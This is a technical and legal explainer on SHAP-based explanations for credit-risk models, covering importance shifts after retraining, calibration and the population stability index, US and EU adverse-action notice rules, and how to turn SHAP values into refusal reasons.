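A variable can change rank after retraining because its link to default has changed or because the model divides importance differently among correlated variables. In the second case, if the variable loses importance, the variables correlated with it gain roughly the same amount.

In the Experian comparison, the time since the last late payment lost 1.6 points of importance when the model changed. The study had already combined variables with a correlation above 0.7, which rules out a shift to a nearly identical variable. The most similar variable in the table, the worst payment status, gained only 0.5 points, so it took up at most about a third of the loss. Some of the rest may have gone to payment variables further down the list. But the 2008 model was also trained on data from the financial crisis, when job losses and falling house prices may have pushed many borrowers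 with clean records into default, which could have made a past late payment less informative.

The simplest way to check whether a change in ranking reflects a change in related variables' combined effect is to add up their SHAP values for each applicant. Schwartz and colleagues note that SHAP sometimes gives one of two highly correlated variables a positive value and the other a negative one. Suppose two utilization variables have values of +0.4 and −0.3 for a typical applicant before retraining, and +0.05 each afterward. Both would fall sharply in the ranking, but their combined effect is +0.1 in both models.

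### A changed influence

A variable's importance depends on how many applicants it affects as well as how strongly it affects them. For example, if a yes-or-no variable for high utilization doesn't interact with other variables, and the reference group has low utilization, the variable's importance is the share of applicants with high utilization multiplied by the size of the effect.

| Situation | Share with high utilization | Effect on log odds | Importance |
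|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20% | +1.0 | 0.20 |
| More such applicants | 30% | +1.0 | 0.30 |
| Stronger effect | 20% | +1.5 | 0.30 |
| Reversed effect | 20% | −1.5 | 0.30 |

The last three rows show the same feature importance but call for different responses. In the second row, more indebted people applied that month, while in the fourth, high utilization lowers the model's predicted risk. Computing SHAP values for both models on the same applicants rules out the second row. Plotting those values against utilization then distinguishes the third row from the fourth.

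Recalibration can change the influence of every variable at once. A common method, Platt scaling, replaces the model's log odds $m$ with $a+bm$, choosing $a$ and $b$ to match observed default rates. If the reference group stays the same, this multiplies every SHAP value by $b$ and leaves the ranking unchanged. If all importances fall by about 20% after retraining, the lender should check the calibration step before looking for changes in borrowers.

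### Causes and their tests

| Cause | Pattern it leaves | Test that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed link to default | On the same applicants, the variable's SHAP values change in size or direction | Refit the baseline design on newer loans and check whether it predicts later loans better |
| Changed applicants | Importance changes even under the baseline model | Run the frozen baseline model on old and new applicants |
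| Changed approval policy | Variables used in the policy cover a narrower range or seem less predictive | Compare approved loans with all applications, and refit on loans that both policies would approve |
| Correlated variables | One variable gains about what a related one loses | Add up their SHAP values for each applicant, then compare the sums |
| Design changes | The change appears without any newer loans | Train the new design on the old loans |
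| Data errors | The change starts on one date, comes from one supplier or affects one value, such as missing entries | Run the same raw files through both versions of the preparation code |
| Noise | The change lies inside the noise band | Refit the baseline with new seeds and samples |

Several causes often act at once, so it helps to retrain in stages and explain the same applicants after each. In the earlier crossed comparison, replacing the model raised the importance of utilization from 0.36 to 0.50 for new applicants. The stages might look like this:

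| Stage | Importance of utilization |
|---|---|
| Baseline model | 0.36 |
| Baseline design, newer loans | 0.40 |
| New variables added | 0.38 |
| New settings as well | 0.50 |

The newer loans account for only 0.04 of the rise and the new settings for 0.12, so changes in borrowers do not explain the whole increase. Because these amounts can depend on the order of the stages, the lender should try a second order before relying on them.

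Even the 0.04 may not reflect a change in how the variable relates to default. The lender can check by scoring newer loans with the baseline model and comparing predicted with actual default rates in each range of the variable. The table shows two possible results.

| Utilization | Baseline prediction | Actual rate if all risk rose | Actual rate if only the link changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 8% | 5% |
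| High | 15% | 23% | 25% |

If risk rose for all borrowers, the log odds of default are about 0.5 higher in both groups. Raising the model's constant corrects the predictions without changing any SHAP values. If only the link between utilization and default changed, defaults rose only among borrowers with high utilization, so a well-adapted model has to give utilization more weight.

In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) found something close to the first pattern in real LendingClub loans. The default rate rose from 15.6% for loans made in 2013 to 23.3% for those made in 2016, also an increase of about 0.5 in log odds. Models trained on the 2013 loans ranked the 2016 borrowers as well as they ranked held-out borrowers from 2013, but their predicted probabilities were too low. Shifting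 only the constant removed 64% to 93% of the calibration error.

They also trained new models on part of the 2016 loans and tested both the old and new models on the rest. The new models' AUC was only 0.008 to 0.016 higher, and some of that gain may come from training on about 234,000 loans instead of 135,000. They didn't compare SHAP values. But if a lender retrained on the 2016 loans and saw a very different SHAP ranking, these results would be a reason to suspect design changes or noise before suspecting a new pattern of default.

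The test could still have missed a moderate change. Shoeibi and colleagues checked this by planting artificial changes that altered 1.5%, 4.6% or 9.2% of the outcomes. Only the largest change produced a clear response, and only in the random forests. A lender can do the same with its own data to learn how large a change must be for its test to detect it.

Ozechi used a different test for a change in the link between the inputs and fraud. A classifier predicts whether a transaction comes from the early or the later period, first from the inputs alone and then with the fraud label added. If the link has changed, adding the label should make the periods easier to tell apart. Accuracy was 68% to 70% with or without the label. However, fewer than 5% of the transactions in the later periods were fraudulent, so even a real change would have affected few predictions. The test should be more sensitive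 in lending, where defaults are often more common, though it needs loans old enough to have outcomes.

### Learning only from approved loans

A new approval policy changes which outcomes the next model can learn from. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, an earlier policy approved 69% of applicants. The approved applicants had a default rate of 3.3%, compared with 8.7% for all applicants.

If the policy uses only recorded variables, approval doesn't change the default probability of people with the same complete record. It does change the averages that a model learns when it leaves out one of those variables. Suppose half of all applicants with a late payment have high utilization and default at a rate of 30%, while the other half default at 10%. Together they default at 20%. A new policy then approves everyone in the low-utilization half but only one in five of the others. Among approved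 borrowers with a late payment, the default rate is

$$\frac{0.10\times1+0.30\times0.2}{1+0.2}=13\%$$

A retrained model without utilization would treat late payments as much less risky than before, although no group of borrowers had changed its behavior.

The problem is worse when underwriters use information that isn't in the data. Suppose applicants with high utilization default at 20%, but underwriters approve only those with convincing explanations, who default at 8%. The retrained model will then predict an 8% default risk for all applicants with high utilization. If the lender stops using underwriters and relies on the model alone, it will approve people who are much riskier than the model predicts.

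Some lenders try to infer the missing outcomes of refused applicants, a practice called reject inference. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) developed such a method in *Fighting Sampling Bias* and concluded that the approach has only modest potential to improve a scorecard. They found it more promising to correct for the missing applicants when evaluating a model. The most direct evidence of these outcomes comes from approving a small random sample of people whom the policy would refuse, but the lender bears the extra defaults.

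Recent loans cause another selection problem because many of them are still running. Suppose 100 three-year loans will eventually produce 15 defaults. After a year, 6 borrowers have defaulted, 14 have repaid early and 80 are still paying. If the lender trains only on loans that have ended, the default rate in the training data is 6 out of 20, or 30%, which is twice the eventual rate of 15%. If 54 borrowers had repaid early instead of 14, the rate would be 6 out of 60, or 10%, which is too low.

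Two of the LendingClub studies used data that excluded unfinished loans. Shoeibi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell how much of the rise in defaults was real. Tiwari kept loans only if borrowers had fully repaid them or the lender had written them off, which left 169,300 from 2017 but only 56,311 from 2018, so part of the apparent shift in applicants may reflect which loans had already ended. A lender can avoid this problem by using loans that have all reached the same minimum age and counting only defaults within a fixed period, such as the first 12 months.

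### The population stability index

Banks don't have to wait for outcomes to see whether their applicants have changed. The population stability index, the sum of $(p_i-q_i)\ln(p_i/q_i)$ over the ranges of a variable, compares the current shares $p_i$ with the shares $q_i$ at development. If applicants with high utilization rise from 20% to 30%, the rest fall from 80% to 70%, and the index is

$$0.10\ln\frac{0.30}{0.20}-0.10\ln\frac{0.70}{0.80}=0.041+0.013=0.054$$

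This shift is below the common warning level of 0.10 and far below the 0.25 that John used, yet it raised the importance of utilization by half in the example above, from 0.20 to 0.30.

The result also depends on the choice of ranges. Suppose 10% of applicants originally had high utilization and another 10% had very high utilization, and all the growth was in the second group. With three ranges instead of two, the same applicants give an index of 0.083. The index also doesn't distinguish a rise from a fall. With two ranges, a fall in the high-utilization share from 30% to 20% also gives 0.054, although it would usually be good news.

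A high index does not necessarily mean that the explanations have changed. In Tiwari's data, the index for utilization rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018, and the index for the interest rate rose from 0.07 to 0.15, while the ranking stayed almost the same. A low index can also be misleading, since *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) points out that a scorecard can look stable while inflation or higher interest rates make its customers less able to pay.

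The index can't show whether a retrained model has adapted well, because its formula includes neither the model's predictions nor repayment outcomes. Its value would be the same whether the model had learned the new pattern of default or a spurious one. Retraining also usually brings the index down to nearly zero, regardless of the new model's quality, because the newer loans become the development sample and $q_i$ is then close to $p_i$.

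### Accuracy and calibration on later loans

To find out whether a model has adapted well, the lender has to test the baseline and retrained models on the same later loans, which neither has seen in training, and measure both ranking and calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the borrowers with a predicted risk of 10% default.

AUC measures only ranking, so it can stay high even when the probabilities are far off. The models that Shoeibi and colleagues trained on 2013 loans kept their AUC in 2016 even though their predictions were off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. If a model's log odds are too low by 0.5, a lender that means to refuse anyone with a default risk above 25% will approve people with a risk of up to about 35%. Correcting the model's constant may be enough to fix such an error, and this recalibration leaves the lender fewer new explanations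 to justify than a full retraining.

The Brier score combines ranking and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. It also depends on how common default is, so comparing it across years can mislead. The Brier score of Tiwari's model fell from 0.161 in 2017 to 0.127 in 2018, but its advantage over predicting the average default rate for everyone shrank from about 10% to only 4%. The default rate had fallen from 23.1% to 15.8%, which lowered the Brier score of that simple forecast from 0.178 to 0.133.

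The 2017 result slightly overstates the model's performance because Tiwari used that year's loans to decide when to stop training. The AUC was 0.71 in both 2017 and 2018, so most of the decline was probably in calibration. In 2018 the predicted probabilities were off by nearly 6 percentage points on average, perhaps because defaults had been more common in earlier years.

Small differences in AUC can also come from sampling error. Even with 56,311 loans, Tiwari's 95% confidence interval for AUC ran from 0.705 to 0.716. Testing both models on the same loans usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference, because an unusual sample tends to affect both AUCs similarly.

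If utilization gains influence after retraining, the lender has good grounds to call the change an adaptation when it lies outside the noise band and the retrained model predicts later loans better, particularly for borrowers with high utilization. If the new model predicts no better, the different SHAP values may just reflect another way of fitting the same borrowers. The lender can compare predictions with repayment only for applicants it approved. Those it refused have no repayment record, so it can't check the model's predictions for the people who will ask for an explanation.

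## What the law requires a refusal notice to say

In the United States, a lender that refuses an applicant must give the actual reasons for the refusal. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a law against discrimination in lending. Regulation B, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), sets out the details.

In 1976, Congress added the duty to give reasons for a refusal. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the duty is meant to make lenders less likely to discriminate and to help applicants learn why they were refused, so they can improve their credit or correct a mistake.

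### Who gets a notice, and when

A lender must send a notice to anyone against whom it takes adverse action, which includes refusing an application, closing an account, refusing to raise a credit limit and making an account's terms worse. A lender that uses a retrained model to rescore existing customers and cuts some of their limits may therefore have to give those customers reasons too.

According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the regulation, a lender has refused an application even at the prequalification stage if it evaluates someone's information, decides not to approve them and tells them so.

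Once the lender has all the information it normally considers, the application is complete and the lender has 30 days to send the notice. It can state the reasons in the notice or tell the applicant how to get them. An applicant who has to ask has 60 days to do so, and the lender then has 30 days to answer. The lender may therefore have to explain a refusal three months after sending the notice. Even if it has started using a retrained model by then, the reasons must come from the model that scored the applicant.

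The rules are looser for businesses with revenue above $1 million. The lender has to notify them within a reasonable time, and 30 days always counts as reasonable.

### Specific and principal reasons

Regulation B requires a lender to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. The lender can't just cite its internal standards or tell applicants their score was too low. The applicant in the first section scored 575 against a cutoff of 600. A notice giving only those two numbers would break the rule, while one citing card utilization and a recent late payment could meet it.

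The reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored, which is another argument against conditional filling. A lender also can't give an incomplete application as the reason for refusal if it had enough data to make a decision. This restriction matters in practice because many credit models can score files with missing entries.

The lender must disclose every principal reason for the refusal, even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with credit. The commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example.

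A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice can say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It also doesn't have to state that the applicant's credit utilization was 85%, that this lowered the score by 15 points, or what level would have led to approval. A lawful notice can therefore be much less informative than the SHAP values it is based on.

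Regulation B doesn't set how much a factor must contribute to be a principal reason, or how many reasons a notice must give. According to the CFPB commentary, more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Many lenders treat four as the limit, but the figure is only advice, and they don't have to reach it. If two variables explain nearly all of a low score, adding two trivial ones makes the notice less accurate. If five variables contribute about equally, leaving one out is risky because lenders must disclose every principal reason.

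When a lender combines a model with other checks, the reasons for a refusal must come from the part the applicant failed. With FinRegLab's cutoffs of 600 and 700, an applicant who scores 575 gets reasons from the model, while one who scores 650 and is refused after a closer review gets reasons from both the model and the review. If a fixed rule leads to an automatic refusal, the lender must name the specific factor that triggered it.

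### Two ways to select the reasons

The commentary describes two acceptable methods for selecting reasons from a scoring system. Both select the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average. The first method uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score, and the second uses the average for all applicants.

The table shows the results of both methods for the applicant with 575 points. The applicant's points come from the scorecard in the first section, and the averages are invented.

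| Variable | Applicant | Average just above the cutoff | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | −15 | −5 | 10 | +6 | 21 |
| Payments 30–59 days late | −14 | −1 | 13 | +3 | 17 |
| Payments 60–89 days late | +3 | +2 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Payments 90 or more days late | +6 | +5 | −1 | +4 | −2 |
| Monthly income | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Real-estate loans | −3 | +1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
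| **Total** | **−25** | **+2** | **27** | **+15** | **40** |

The leading reason is the late payment under the first method and utilization under the second. In this example, people who narrowly pass also have fairly high utilization, so the applicant's 85% stands out less among them. The regulation allows either result.

On a scorecard, these shortfalls are the applicant's SHAP values in points, with the sign reversed. The average points in each comparison group represent the reference group, as in the formula for linear models in the second section. A lender using SHAP with either comparison group on a scorecard would therefore select the same reasons as the official method.

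Boosted trees don't give each factor its own score, so a lender can't apply either method to them directly. The CFPB commentary accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either one, but it doesn't define the phrase or describe a test. A lender using SHAP on boosted trees can argue that SHAP gives the same results as the official methods on models where those methods work. The argument is reasonable, but the commentary doesn't confirm it, and it depends on a suitable reference group, which the next section discusses.

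Lenders may calculate the averages while developing the scoring system or while using it. After retraining, they need new averages because the retrained model assigns different points and may pass different applicants.

### The separate duty to explain a credit score

When a lender bases a refusal partly or wholly on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires it to disclose that it relied on outside information. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose both the score and the key factors that lowered it. Applicants can then get a free copy of their report and dispute any errors.

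| | ECOA | FCRA |
|---|---|---|
| What the lender explains | Its decision | The credit score it used |
| Number of reasons | Not fixed, with about four as a guide | Up to four key factors, or five if credit inquiries are one of them |
| Order | Not specified | By effect on the score |

The two lists can differ. Suppose a lender's model combines a credit bureau's score with the income stated on the application. The bureau's score may be low because of high utilization and a short credit history, while the main reason for the refusal is low income. SHAP values for the lender's model can't supply the key factors for the bureau's score, because a different model produced that score.

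If a lender refuses an application because of delinquent debts in a credit report, ECOA requires it to give those debts as the reason. Disclosing the key factors doesn't satisfy ECOA, and neither does telling the applicant that a credit report contributed to the refusal.

The required order also makes some changes after retraining matter more under the FCRA than under ECOA. If utilization and late payments swap first and second place, the ECOA notice can list the same two reasons as before. But if the lender's own score meets the FCRA's definition of a credit score, the lender has to reverse their order in the list of key factors.

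### The circulars on complex models

The CFPB addressed machine learning in two circulars, which are policy statements for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. In the first, it concluded that the notice duty applies regardless of the technology a lender uses. A lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal, and it can't defend itself by saying that it doesn't understand the model.

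A footnote describes explanations calculated after a model has made its prediction as approximations. Lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of these approximations, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models." SHAP is one of these methods, but the warning applies to some uses of it more than others. TreeSHAP's calculation is exact, so a lender using it on boosted trees has to defend its choice of reference group and its method of filling in omitted features more than the arithmetic.

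This footnote is the closest the US rules come to covering SHAP. ECOA, the FCRA, Regulation B, its commentary and the two circulars don't mention SHAP by name, and they neither approve nor prohibit it. A lender therefore can't defend an inaccurate reason by saying it came from SHAP.

The second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), concerns the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms. The CFPB concluded that lenders may not rely on the checklist when its reasons don't specifically and accurately reflect why they refused the applicant. If the true reason is missing, lenders have to change the checklist or add to it. For example, if a model refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason, even if the lender thinks of profession as a sign of future income.

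Neither circular is in force in December 2026. The CFPB withdrew both at the same time as dozens of other documents, and its online list, *Withdrawn Guidance*, gives the date as May 12, 2025. In the withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), acting director Russell Vought said the agency would issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the compliance burden. He raised no specific objection to either circular and described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final."

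The withdrawal has a limited effect on notices because the circulars were not binding and most of their content restated Regulation B and its commentary, which still apply. For example, the rule against checking the closest item on a sample form comes from the regulation's appendix. Lenders no longer have the CFPB's explicit view that complexity is no excuse and that they must validate explanations calculated after the fact, but both points still follow fairly directly from the requirement that reasons be accurate.

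However, enforcement may be weaker. The CFPB said in its notice that it was cutting its enforcement to what the law requires, partly because other federal agencies and the states have overlapping powers. Applicants can also sue lenders under ECOA.

### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

The CFPB issued a rule amending Regulation B on April 22, 2026, and it took effect on July 21. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency's page on the regulation, summarizes three changes:

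- **Disparate impact.** The CFPB removed the regulation's "effects test" and stated that ECOA doesn't recognize disparate-impact liability. This is liability for a policy that treats everyone alike on paper but harms a protected group without a legitimate business justification.
- **Discouragement.** The ban on discouraging people from applying now focuses on statements of an intent to discriminate.
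- **Special purpose credit programs.** Lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for these programs, which aim to help disadvantaged groups get credit.

The changes do not cover the duty to give reasons. The Government Accountability Office, which reports to Congress on major rules, lists the same three subjects in its report. The CFPB's August 2026 version of the commentary on notices still contained the two comparison methods and the requirement to disclose every principal reason.

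A variable can be an accurate reason for refusal and still put one group at a disadvantage. The rule change removes one basis in Regulation B for challenging the use of such a variable, but the lender still has to disclose it if it was a principal reason.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations filed the first, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), in Washington, D.C., on May 27, arguing that the rule dismantles some of ECOA's fundamental protections. The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29. The second suit targets the same three changes, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

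The CFPB's answer in the October case isn't due until late December at the earliest, because a federal agency normally has 60 days after being served to answer a complaint. The case doesn't challenge the notice duty, so lenders would have to keep giving specific reasons whichever side won.

### Colorado and the European Union

States can add their own duties. Colorado's law on automated decisions takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version passed in 2024 required companies that use AI in lending decisions to give refused applicants the principal reasons, including how and to what degree the system contributed, and to disclose the type and source of the data. Legislators have since changed the law, so lenders should check the version that takes effect in 2027 instead of relying on summaries of the original.

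European Union law requires companies to explain more about how they used a person's data than Regulation B does. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved." In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit bureau itself makes such a decision when it produces a score that a lender relies on heavily.

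In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone company's refusal of a €10-a-month contract, the court said this information must let people understand which of their data were used and how. A complex formula isn't enough, but the court suggested that showing how far different data would have changed the result could help. SHAP values alone don't identify a change that would have led to approval.

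The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, deals specifically with lending. When a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer's ability to repay, the consumer can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their own view and a review of the decision. The EU's AI Act also provides for an explanation of an AI system's role in certain credit decisions, but only if the model counts as AI. Poretschkin examined that question using scorecards.

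## Turning SHAP values into reasons for refusal

A credit model may use hundreds of variables, each with its own SHAP value, but a refusal notice usually gives about four reasons in plain words. A lender can get from the values to the notice in seven steps:

1. Choose the reference group.
2. Calculate the applicant's SHAP values against that group.
3. Group related variables and find the value of each group.
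4. Keep the groups that worsened the score. In log odds of default, these have positive values.
5. Map each group to a reason code.
6. Rank the reasons by size.
7. Word the notice.

A lender should group related variables and add up their SHAP values before discarding the favorable values. If two utilization variables have values of +0.4 and −0.3, as in an earlier example, a lender that discards the negative value first would count 0.4 for utilization instead of 0.1 and might wrongly make it the leading reason. But values should offset each other only if the variables describe the same thing. If a group called "payment history" combines a recent late payment with ten years of on-time car payments, the good record could hide the late payment.

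The lender chooses the reference group and the mapping from variables to reason codes while developing the model. It has to review both after retraining, because different applicants may pass and new variables need reason codes.

### Choosing the reference group

The table adds two references to the earlier comparison for the applicant who scored 575 against a cutoff of 600. It shows how many points the applicant lost on each variable relative to each reference. The reference points are invented. The table omits the two variables for more serious late payments because they didn't count against the applicant.

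| Variable | Just above the cutoff | All applicants | Approved applicants | Best attainable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 10 | 21 | 25 | 35 |
| Payments 30–59 days late | 13 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Real-estate loans | 4 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Monthly income | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |

The late payment is the leading reason only when the reference group is applicants just above the cutoff. Income comes last in three columns but third in the final one. This applicant's income is fairly ordinary, but the card gives many points for a very high income.

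According to FinRegLab, many lenders compare refused applicants with approved ones. To do this, they have to override the default in much SHAP software, which is to compare against a random sample of the data used to develop the model. Approved applicants are a natural comparison, but many of them are far safer than they needed to be to get approved. Much of the gap between them and the refused applicant then has nothing to do with the refusal, as with the very safe record that Nair and colleagues used.

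*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues for a reference close to the cutoff. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, so the comparison should reflect the standard for approval. One of the two methods in the official commentary also uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Applicants who want to improve also need to know where they fell short of qualifying, which may differ from where they fell short of an excellent record.

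The commentary's other option is the average of all applicants, which works poorly for a lender that refuses most people. If the average score were 560, the applicant with 575 would be better than average, and their SHAP values would add up to an advantage. Some variables would still have counted against them, but the total would not explain a refusal.

In *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, McBurnett, Turner and colleagues at Equifax, a credit bureau that sells its own scoring models, prefer to compare applicants with the best attainable score. On a scale of 300 to 850, someone with 600 points is 75 below an average of 675 but 250 below the maximum. They argue that a refusal is difficult or impossible to explain by comparison with the average, because some SHAP values are then favorable and others unfavorable. This overstates the difficulty, since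 the commentary accepts a comparison with the average and the lender can set the favorable values aside.

The best attainable score has the practical advantage that, as FinRegLab notes, the reference stays the same when the lender moves its cutoff. But there may be no real person with the best value on every variable, and in some models the best record is hard to find. McBurnett and colleagues set every variable in an XGBoost model to the end of its range that should have been safest. The resulting record scored 964, but some real customers scored higher.

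Nair and colleagues also consider using the point on the approval boundary nearest to the applicant as the reference, which shows the smallest changes that would have led to approval. However, the boundary is an estimate, and the lender would have to justify a different reference for every applicant.

For most lenders, applicants just above the cutoff are the best default choice of reference group, but this group changes with the model. Sudjianto and Burakov took applicants who narrowly passed under an XGBoost model and scored them with models built with two other boosting programs, keeping the approval rate the same. Between 78% and 87% still passed. After retraining, lenders therefore need a new group for notices, although they still need a fixed group to compare the retrained model with the baseline.

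### All near-passing applicants or only similar ones

The leading reason for a refusal can change depending on which references are chosen, even when all of them narrowly passed. Sudjianto and Burakov tested this on simulated credit files, with a model that refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. They explained 400 refusals in each of five runs, comparing each refused applicant with 50 references whose log odds of default were no more than 0.3 below the cutoff.

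They first drew the references at random from this group. Switching to the 50 people most similar to the applicant, those who shared a leaf with the applicant in the most trees, changed the leading factor for 32% of the refused applicants. The most common change was from delinquency to revolving credit, for 11%, while 5% changed the other way. Using a different boosting program with the same references changed the leading factor for only 3% to 6%.

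The table shows one applicant, who had an account at least 90 days past due and was using 53% of a $30,809 revolving credit limit.

| Factor | Random near-passing references | Most similar near-passing references |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| File age | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Recent credit seeking | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Installment debt | −0.13 | −0.01 |
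| Public record | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| **Total gap** | **1.76** | **1.75** |

The random references also used 53% of their limits on average, so utilization couldn't explain why they passed and the applicant didn't. Only 54% of them had any delinquency. All the similar references had a delinquency, but they used only 27% of their limits on average. Switching to the similar references therefore shifted most of the gap from delinquency to revolving credit.

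Sudjianto and Burakov selected this applicant because the change was especially large, so most switches will have a smaller effect. The direction of the change is still easy to understand, because reference applicants who share an applicant's problem reduce that problem's SHAP value.

With the random references, file age would be the second reason for refusal, even though the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. The researchers had built the simulation so that a young file lowered risk at high utilization. A lender whose model had learned such a pattern would still have to disclose file age if it was a principal reason, even if it looked odd to the applicant.

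Random references from the near-passing group seem the safer choice for notices. They are closer to the commentary's method, and they don't hide an applicant's problem just because the lender chose references who share it. The similarity rule also depends on the model's leaves, so retraining can change who counts as similar even if the same people pass.

### Grouping related variables

FinRegLab gives an example of an applicant whose eight most influential variables come down to four reasons. The reference group is approved borrowers.

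| Reason | SHAP values of its variables | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Too many recent delinquencies on credit cards | Bank cards, last 30 days: 0.2; retail cards, last 30 days: 0.2; bank cards, last 90 days: 0.15; retail cards, last 90 days: 0.15 | 0.7 |
| Credit utilization too high | Today: 0.1; six-month average: 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Unsecured balances too high | Total unsecured credit: 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Recent bankruptcies | Last five years: 0.1 | 0.1 |

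Without grouping, the four largest SHAP values all relate to card delinquencies. A notice with four reasons would list the same problem four times, and the applicant would learn nothing about the other three problems.

FinRegLab suggests grouping variables by first looking at how the developers built them. For example, the average, highest and lowest card balance all come from the same information. Some lenders then look for correlated variables, but a correlation is only a reason to consider grouping them. Income and credit limits may rise together, yet an applicant would check them in different places and correct them in different ways.

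With rare exceptions, each variable should belong to only one reason. Otherwise the lender would count its effect twice.

### Adding the values or treating the group as one variable

FinRegLab considers it valid to add up the SHAP values in a group because they "can be summed and retain their meaning." The sum is the correct total of the individual shares, and the totals for all groups still add up to the score gap. But a group's sum may differ from the SHAP value the group would get if the analyst revealed all its variables together.

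In the earlier example, two late-payment variables interact with utilization. Suppose the three add 0.6 to the log odds only when all are present, and the reference person has none of them. Adding the individual SHAP values gives late payments 0.4 and utilization 0.2, while treating late payments as one unit gives late payments and utilization 0.3 each.

This can change the leading reason. Suppose high utilization also adds 0.15 on its own.

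| Method | Late payments | Utilization | Leading reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the individual values | 0.40 | 0.35 | Late payments |
| Treat late payments as one unit | 0.30 | 0.45 | Utilization |

The sum also depends on how many columns the developer uses. If the same 0.6 required one late-payment column and high utilization, late payments would get 0.3. They would get 0.4 with two columns and 0.5 with five. Retraining with more late-payment columns could therefore move late payments up the list of reasons without changing this applicant's score. If the columns are treated as one unit, their value stays at 0.3.

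Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) prove in *groupShapley* that the two methods agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. They need independence because they use conditional filling. With independent filling, which suits refusal notices better, the first condition alone is enough.

The methods also agree under independent filling if no interaction involves more than two variables. A variable in the group then gets half of any interaction with a variable outside it, whichever method the lender uses. Boosted trees with a depth of two meet this condition because no path tests more than two variables, but deeper trees usually don't.

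Nair and colleagues' simulated card data show how large the difference can be. For one refused applicant with a default probability of 86%, the three late-payment variables had SHAP values of 1.850, 0.984 and 1.712, which sum to 4.546. When the researchers treated each set of related variables as one unit, the late-payment value was 4.476. The values of the two balance variables sum to −0.173, but their joint value was −0.328. Credit age was on its own in both calculations, but its value rose from 1.565 to 1.785 because grouping the other variables changed its share of the interactions. Late payments and credit age remained this applicant's top two reasons.

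A notice presents each group as a single factor, which is a good reason to calculate the group's value as one unit. The amount of computation is manageable when there are few groups. Sudjianto and Burakov used six, which require 64 model runs per reference, or 3,200 runs for an applicant with 50 references. Some lenders have started using Owen values, which first divide the score gap among the groups and then divide each group's share among its variables. The Owen values in a group add up to the group's value as one unit.

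Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer adding individual values, partly because calculating them takes longer. The extra time is less of a concern for boosted trees, because TreeSHAP calculates individual values quickly. A lender that adds individual values can calculate both versions for a sample of refusals and check how often the reasons differ.

### Problems that count only in combination

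Shapley's formula can also give a low rank to the problem whose correction would help the applicant most. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilization together add 4 to the log odds, but neither adds anything alone, so correcting either one would remove all 4. Delinquency adds 3 on its own, and credit inquiries add 2.5. The formula splits the 4 equally, giving short history and utilization SHAP values of 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries.

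Correcting utilization alone would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. But because utilization is not listed, the applicant would have no reason to check whether the credit bureau had reported it correctly.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone is an unreliable alternative to using SHAP values. Suppose a model applies the same penalty for a late payment, a bankruptcy or both. If an applicant has both, removing either one would leave the penalty in place, so this method would give no weight to either. Shapley's formula would divide the penalty equally between them.

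Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that settles the choice, but in their main example the difficulty comes mostly from giving only two reasons. All four factors have SHAP values between 2 and 3, and a lender that listed all four would tell the applicant about utilization. Before leaving out a reason, a lender should therefore check whether its SHAP value is much smaller than those of the reasons given.

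### Wording the notice

A group's SHAP value doesn't show which of its variables to name. In Sudjianto and Burakov's example, the revolving credit group includes the applicant's limit, balance and utilization. The applicant's limit of $30,809 was close to the average of $29,493 for the similar references, but the balance of $16,229 was about twice their average. The reason "balances too high compared with credit limits" would therefore fit this applicant, but "credit limits too low" would not.

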